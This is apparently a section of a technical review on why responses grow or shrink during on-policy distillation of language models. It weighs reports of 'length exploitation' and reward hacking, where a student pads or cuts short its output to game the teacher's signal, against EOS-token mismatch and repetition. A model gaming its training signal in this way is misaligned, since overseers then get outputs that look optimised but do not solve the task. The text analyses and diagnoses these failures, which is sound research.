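The score should not depend on length, and the length limit should be high enough that truncation is rare. A checker that reads only a short final answer would work if the starting model's short and long responses are about equally accurate. The calculations in earlier sections then give different predictions for the two rules. With the sum, correct responses may get shorter while the policy has drifted from the reference model in ways that earn no reward, but their lengths should return towards the reference model's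 as training converges. With the mean, long correct responses should keep gaining probability.

Two further comparisons would rule out other explanations:

- **Fixed length.** If every response has exactly 200 tokens, as in the early experiments that always sampled a set number, the sum and the matched mean are the same penalty. Any remaining difference between the runs would be noise or a bug.
- **A terse and a wordy reference model.** Under anchoring, a larger β should move each policy towards its own reference model's length. If summed KL shortens responses for its own sake, policies should fall below the reference length in both cases.

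Each run should also report KL within narrow bands of response length, to separate changes in length from changes in wording.

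## Length exploitation in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, on text that the student has written. The student is the policy and the teacher is the reference model. After the student writes a response, the teacher reads it in a single pass, and the code credits each sampled token with its negative log-ratio:

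$$a_t = -\ell_t = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The signal $a_t$ is positive where the teacher gives the sampled token more probability than the student does, and negative where it gives less.

In reward-based training, the reward can change response length independently of the KL penalty. Distillation has no reward, so the KL is the whole training signal and its effect on length is easier to see. Length can still change because the student is learning to imitate the teacher. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training. On competition problems, the teacher averaged about 3,090 tokens and the student averaged 1,180 before distillation, so imitation could explain growth to around 3,000. After 100 rounds of training, the student averaged 8,160 tokens, and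 99.4% of its responses hit the length limit.

### Padding and early stopping

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour length exploitation and reports two forms of it. The students are Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B, the same model after chat training. The teachers come from the same family, and some had further GRPO training. Each batch had 128 mathematics problems, with one response of up to 16,384 tokens per problem.

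In one run, a GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B. Responses grew until they hit the length limit and broke off without a final answer, so accuracy collapsed, but the average signal kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute this to padding. Suppose the reasoning takes $m$ tokens whose signals add up to a negative total $S$, and the student then adds $n$ tokens of filler with an average signal of $f$. The average signal over the response is

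$$\frac{S + n f}{m + n}.$$

On their account, filler pushes this average towards zero, and the student escapes the penalty for its poor reasoning.

In another run, the teacher was a GRPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Late in training, the student wrote only very short responses, and the average signal was high. The explanation is that the student wrote a stock opening such as "We are given the problem", which the teacher gave a high probability, and stopped before the riskier reasoning. The average signal was higher over the opening alone than over a full attempt.

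### What the update can reward

The padding equation does not quite support the conclusion drawn from it. As more filler is added, the average approaches $f$, which is zero only if the filler's signals average zero. Filler that is less likely under the teacher than the reasoning would make the average worse.

The explanation for early stopping runs into the sign of the signal. At any prefix, the expected value of $a_t$ is minus the next-token KL, so it cannot be positive. That applies to these runs, because Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p restriction. One response can have a positive total by luck, but an opening cannot supply positive credit on average. (The per-response average can come out slightly positive over many responses, because dividing by $T$ biases it. The expected total cannot.)

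A rising average signal normally means that the KL per token is falling towards zero, as it should in distillation. Accuracy can still fall if the student moves to text that doesn't solve the problem but to which both models assign similar probabilities.

Their comparison of a short opening with a full attempt also leaves out the signal for EOS. Suppose a full attempt has 1,000 tokens at −0.3 each, and a short response stops after five tokens at −0.3 each. At that point, the teacher gives EOS a probability of one in a million, while the student almost always chooses it. The EOS signal is therefore −13.8, so the short response totals −15.3, against −300 for the full attempt. But its average is −2.6 per token, more than eight times worse. Training could therefore favor cutting responses short like this if it credited the student with the sum, but not if it credited the student with the mean.

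The published update uses neither. It multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by that token's own $a_t$, which gives only the own-token part of the KL gradient. So the update doesn't reward filler for diluting earlier penalties or EOS for avoiding later ones.

Other ways of assigning credit could reward one of the two failures, but none in the table rewards both.

| Credit for each token | Padding a poor response | Stopping after the opening |
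|---|---|---|
| its own signal (the published update) | no credit | no credit |
| the sum of its own and later signals | penalised | rewarded if the avoided penalties exceed the EOS penalty |
| the average over the whole response | rewarded if the filler's signal is above the average | penalised unless the teacher also finds EOS likely |

Wang and colleagues trained with verl, which can assign credit in more than one way. They don't say which routine or aggregation rule they used, and they don't link to any code. The objections about filler and the sign of the signal hold regardless, and the objection about credit holds if their code followed the published equations.

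### Two tokens for the same ending

A student may also write too much because training has removed its way of stopping. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the same pair of models as Cui and colleagues, with a limit of 7,168 tokens. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ends a text with an end-of-document token. The chat-trained teacher ends its answers with an end-of-turn token, to which the student gives a probability of about $10^{-11}$.

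The student and teacher use different EOS tokens. The teacher gives the student's EOS token very little probability, so the student gets a strongly negative signal for stopping, even where the teacher would have stopped too. The teacher's EOS token almost never appears in the student's responses, so training has almost no chance to reinforce it. At the last position of each response, the student's probability for its own EOS token fell from about 0.8 early in training to near zero. In one example, the student reached the right answer after 1,094 tokens and then repeated a "Final Answer" block 704 times, until it hit the limit.

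Hypothetical probabilities can illustrate the KL at the end of a complete answer. The teacher assigns 0.9 to its end-of-turn token, one in a million to the student's end-of-document token, and about 0.1 in total to all other tokens. The student assigns 0.8 to its end-of-document token and splits the remaining 0.2 among the other tokens in the same proportions as the teacher.

| At this prefix | Next-token KL |
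|---|---|
| Student stops with its own token | 11.0 |
| Student never stops and copies the teacher's other tokens | 2.3 |
| Student stops as before, and both endings count as one action | 0.04 |

Never stopping does lower the student's KL at this prefix, by almost 9 nats. The KL is correct for token strings, but a reader would see no difference between the two endings.

Leaving later tokens out of the gradient makes the problem worse. Yang and colleagues prove that the own-token update gives stopping less upward push than the full gradient does. The shortfall is $p\,C$, where $p$ is the student's probability of stopping and $C$ is the KL it can expect after this token. In the example, the own-token push on the student's EOS token is −2.1. If continuing adds another 14 nats, or about six tokens at 2.3 nats each, the missing push is +2.2. The full gradient would therefore leave the stopping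 probability roughly unchanged, while the own-token update lowers it.

They tried four fixes on the Qwen3 pair:

| Fix | What the code does | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stopping set | stops generating at either token | almost none |
| Teacher mapping | moves the teacher's whole stopping probability to the student's EOS token | close to the teacher's length |
| Merged EOS | adds up each model's stopping probabilities and treats stopping as one action | close to the teacher's length |
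| Single EOS | maps the teacher's probability and removes the student's other stopping tokens | close to the teacher's length |

The first fix fails because the student almost never samples the second token, and its own token is still penalized. The other three correct the signal itself and keep the student's stopping probability from collapsing. Since the runs differed only in how they treated EOS, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused most of the growth.

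Merging the EOS tokens also shortened responses for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though Llama's responses remained much longer than the teacher's. The two Gemma models have the same two stopping tokens in their configuration files, but each assigns a higher probability to a different one, so an engineer has to look at the probabilities to find the mismatch.

Responses can still grow longer after the fix. Yang and colleagues distilled the final version of K2-Horizon-7B into public checkpoints from earlier stages of its training. Students from the middle of training or later already used the teacher's EOS token, and their response lengths stayed stable. The pretrained student gave that token enough probability to sample it and learned to use it, but later in the 400-step run the probabilities of both EOS tokens fell and nearly every response reached the length limit. The same happened more gradually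 with merged EOS tokens. The researchers suggest that the missing push from later tokens may contribute, but they leave the cause open.

Models did not always lose ability when their responses grew longer. When the grader used the last boxed answer, accuracy gains often persisted despite severe growth in length. Scores were more sensitive to the repetition when the grader used only the final 300 characters.

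### Clipping and log compression

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which limit extreme token signals. One clips $a_t$ to a range with a lower and an upper bound. The other replaces it with

$$\operatorname{sign}(a_t)\,\log(1+|a_t|),$$

which leaves small values nearly unchanged, so −0.1 becomes −0.095, while −13.6 becomes −2.7. Clipping only the negative log-ratios to zero, as AlpacaFarm did, distorts the penalty even close to the reference model. These two remedies leave a signal of zero at zero and never reverse the order of two signals. Provided that the clipping range includes zero in its interior, the student's updates still come to rest only when it matches the teacher.

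The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | Plain distillation | Clipping | Log compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The gains from clipping are modest, and a score of 28.1 doesn't look like the result of a collapsed run, so the plain distillation scores may come from checkpoints before the collapse. With the 4B teacher, clipping also shortened responses. For Qwen3-1.7B, the student in the padding run, Wang and colleagues report results with clipping (45.2% on AIME 2024 with the 4B teacher) but none for plain distillation.

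Neither remedy changes how the code divides by length, so if students were padding responses to dilute an average, they would still have that incentive after clipping. The EOS mismatch better explains the shorter responses, because that run pairs a base student with a chat-trained teacher from the same family as the pair Yang and colleagues studied. In the invented example, log compression cuts the push against the student's EOS token to about a sixth, from −2.1 to −0.34, so the student would take much longer to lose its ability to stop. A direct test would combine clipping with merged EOS tokens and check whether clipping still shortened responses.

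### Repetition

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, describe a more abrupt failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on worked solutions, then distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and OpenThinker3-7B into them. At first accuracy rose and repetition was rare, although about half of the smaller student's training responses already hit the length limit. Then, within about 30 steps, almost all responses hit the limit, and accuracy dropped sharply. Between 30% and 60% of responses ended in text so repetitive that a standard compression program shrank the last 10,000 characters more than tenfold.

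Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which repeated tokens get a better signal than other tokens, so training makes repetition more common, and repeated tokens then make up more of the next update. After the collapse, repeated tokens were about 30% of all tokens, and their average signal was 4 to 9 times that of the rest.

That ratio is hard to interpret. If both averages were positive, the average over all tokens would also be positive, which can't happen with correct sampling. If both were negative, repetition would get the larger penalty. The log-probabilities are easier to interpret. At the moment of collapse, both models' log-probabilities rose, but the teacher's rose more, so the average signal jumped.

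Ordinary imitation can make repetitive responses longer, even when the update gives no token credit for the added length. Suppose a sentence has already appeared twenty times. The teacher would hardly ever write such a passage itself, but given one, it assigns the next repeated token a probability of 0.99, while the student assigns it 0.95. The next-token KL is only 0.04 nats, and the own-token update moves the student towards 0.99. If the student reaches 0.99, the average run of repeated tokens before it breaks off grows from about 20 to 100. The KL per token falls because the student has become more like the teacher at prefixes where the teacher gives no useful guidance.

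Luo and colleagues' remedy combines a KL penalty towards the initial student with supervised training on complete, correct solutions. For the 1.5B student, average accuracy was 28.0% with plain distillation, 29.7% with the penalty added, and 35.7% with both the penalty and the supervised training. Most of the gain came from training on the solutions, which also give the student examples of finished responses. The EOS mismatch is less clearly a cause in these runs, which Yang and colleagues cite as a case of length growth without the same difference in declared stopping tokens.

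### A preference that exists before training

Cui and colleagues interpret the collapse as reward hacking, in which the teacher acts as a flawed reward model. Before training, they sampled responses from the student and sorted them into ten groups by average signal. In the teacher-student pair that later collapsed, the groups with the highest signal had more overlong and repetitive responses, and almost none of their answers were correct. In a successful pair, whose teacher was trained from the student's starting model with reinforcement learning, the highest groups had shorter and more accurate responses.

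This shows that a long, bad response can have a low measured KL per token without any training to exploit it. But averaging over the response can also favour truncated text regardless of its quality. If the teacher and student use different EOS tokens, every response that ends normally includes a signal of perhaps −13.6 at its EOS token. This lowers the average of a 200-token response by 0.068, while a truncated response lacks the EOS token and therefore the penalty. The sorting cannot separate this effect from the teacher's tolerance of repetition. The successful pair would not have this problem, since its teacher presumably inherited the student's EOS token.

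The same problem affects a measure Wang and colleagues use to judge teachers, the average signal on correct responses minus the average on wrong ones. It stayed below zero for the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B, which they take to mean that this teacher misleads the student. But long or truncated wrong answers would also lower the measure.

Masking the responses that reached the length limit raised the average accuracy of Cui and colleagues' student from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to the loss. Starting from a student with supervised fine-tuning raised it to 16.4% and avoided the collapse from the beginning. The benefit of fine-tuning fits the EOS explanation, because fine-tuning can teach the student to end responses as the teacher does. The benefit of masking fits less well, because masking keeps the finished responses, where the student's EOS token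 is penalized, and discards those that have no EOS token. Length still recovered with masking, which suggests that repetition also contributed to the collapse.

### Distilling on short and fixed texts

Two further studies varied how much text the student trains on. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3 teachers into Qwen3-0.6B-Base using the first 128 or 4,096 tokens of each response, and computed the KL exactly over the whole vocabulary. They also varied which model generated the training text and the direction of the KL. Reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as in the distillation runs described above, and forward KL swaps the arguments. The table shows the average response length on grade-school problems with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and responses limited to 8,192 tokens.

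| Training text written by | KL direction | Trained on 128 tokens | Trained on 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | reverse | 521 | 8,166 |
| Student | forward | 1,396 | 582 |
| Teacher | reverse | 450 | 7,286 |
| Teacher | forward | 1,012 | 4,807 |

The third row is the most informative because the teacher had written the training text in advance, so the student could not change its length. After long training, the student's own responses still ran almost to the limit. Length exploitation during training cannot explain this. Noise from sampled tokens cannot explain it either, because the KL was exact.

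The student with 8,166-token responses also answered 69.8% of these problems correctly, compared with 66.1% for the student with 521-token responses. The first student could still solve the problems, so its main problem was failing to stop.

Zhao and colleagues connect the growth to a loss of variety in the student's output under reverse KL. The EOS mismatch would also fit most of the table, since these are again base students with chat-trained teachers. A 128-token training text usually ends before the solution does, so training rarely touches the student's EOS token. On longer texts, reverse KL pushes that token down but cannot easily raise the end-of-turn token in its place, because its gradient for each token is proportional to the student's probability. In the invented example, where the student gives the end-of-turn token a probability of $10^{-11}$, reverse KL pushes it up by about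 $4\times10^{-10}$ and forward KL by 0.9. The mismatch is probably not the only cause, because two of the four long runs with forward KL, counting those with an 8B teacher, still averaged more than 3,000 tokens on grade-school problems.

Their own remedy starts with short training texts and lengthens them only while the student's output stays varied enough. With the 4B teacher, this cut the average response length over four benchmarks from 8,185 to 2,688 tokens and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 40.0%. Mixing the two KL directions also kept length stable if forward KL had most of the weight.

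*Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops every training response after about 100 tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student and Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, this gave 65.9% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for full-length distillation, and much shorter responses.

| Model | Average length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 990 |
| Teacher | 1,210 |
| Student trained on full responses | 1,480 |
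| Student trained on the first 100 tokens | 460 |

Training on the first 100 tokens also lowered the KL at later, untrained positions by 30% to 40%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the early tokens set the plan for the rest of the response, much as the opening words of a refusal do. This student's responses are shorter and have less KL at each position, so their summed KL has very probably fallen, partly because of length. But the student seldom finished a response during training, so the lower KL of short responses can hardly be why it learned to be brief.

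The paper also tested how well the teacher solves problems when it continues the student's text. The teacher solved 65.3% of MATH-500 when given only the problem, 62.7% when continuing from the student's first 100 tokens, and 51.8% when continuing from the first 300. So late in a response, matching the teacher's next-token probabilities may no longer mean solving the problem the way the teacher would.

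Distillation can also hold length down. *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a delayed average of the student as the teacher. The method applies ordinary reinforcement learning to unsolved problems and distillation to solved ones. On problems the model could already solve, distillation brought response length from 19.0% above that of the shortest equally accurate checkpoint to 3.7% below it. The best version used forward KL and always included the stopping tokens in the comparison. A teacher this close to its student ends responses the same way, so the conditions for the EOS failure are absent.

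### Lower KL or a failure to stop

The argument that a policy lowers its KL by changing length depends on the two runs that Wang and colleagues describe. A mismatch between the models' end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens does not easily explain either run. In the padding run, both models had chat training and presumably shared an EOS token. In the early-stopping run, the tokens probably differed, but that should have made the responses longer.

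| Observation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Base students run to the limit (Yang and colleagues) | failure to stop, since merging the EOS tokens largely prevents it |
| Students trained on the teacher's text run to the limit (Zhao and colleagues) | failure to stop, since they could not choose the training length |
| Sudden repetition (Luo and colleagues) | imitation of the teacher on repeated text, with a lower KL per token as a result |
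| Collapse of Qwen3-1.7B-Base (Cui and colleagues) | failure to stop and repetition together |
| Late growth in K2-Horizon (Yang and colleagues) | failure to stop, cause unknown |
| Growth of Qwen3-1.7B (Wang and colleagues) | probably repetition, though padding is possible if the code credited whole-response averages |
| Very short responses (Wang and colleagues) | possibly a policy lowering its summed KL, if the code credited later tokens |

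In most of these cases, the measured KL per token fell as responses grew, but the fall looks like a by-product of the growth. The early-stopping run is the best candidate for a case where the KL drove the length, and its logs could show whether it did. If the student learned to stop early because this avoided later penalties, the summed KL should have dropped sharply while the signal at the EOS token stayed strongly negative. A high signal at EOS would mean that the teacher also assigned a high probability to ending those responses there.
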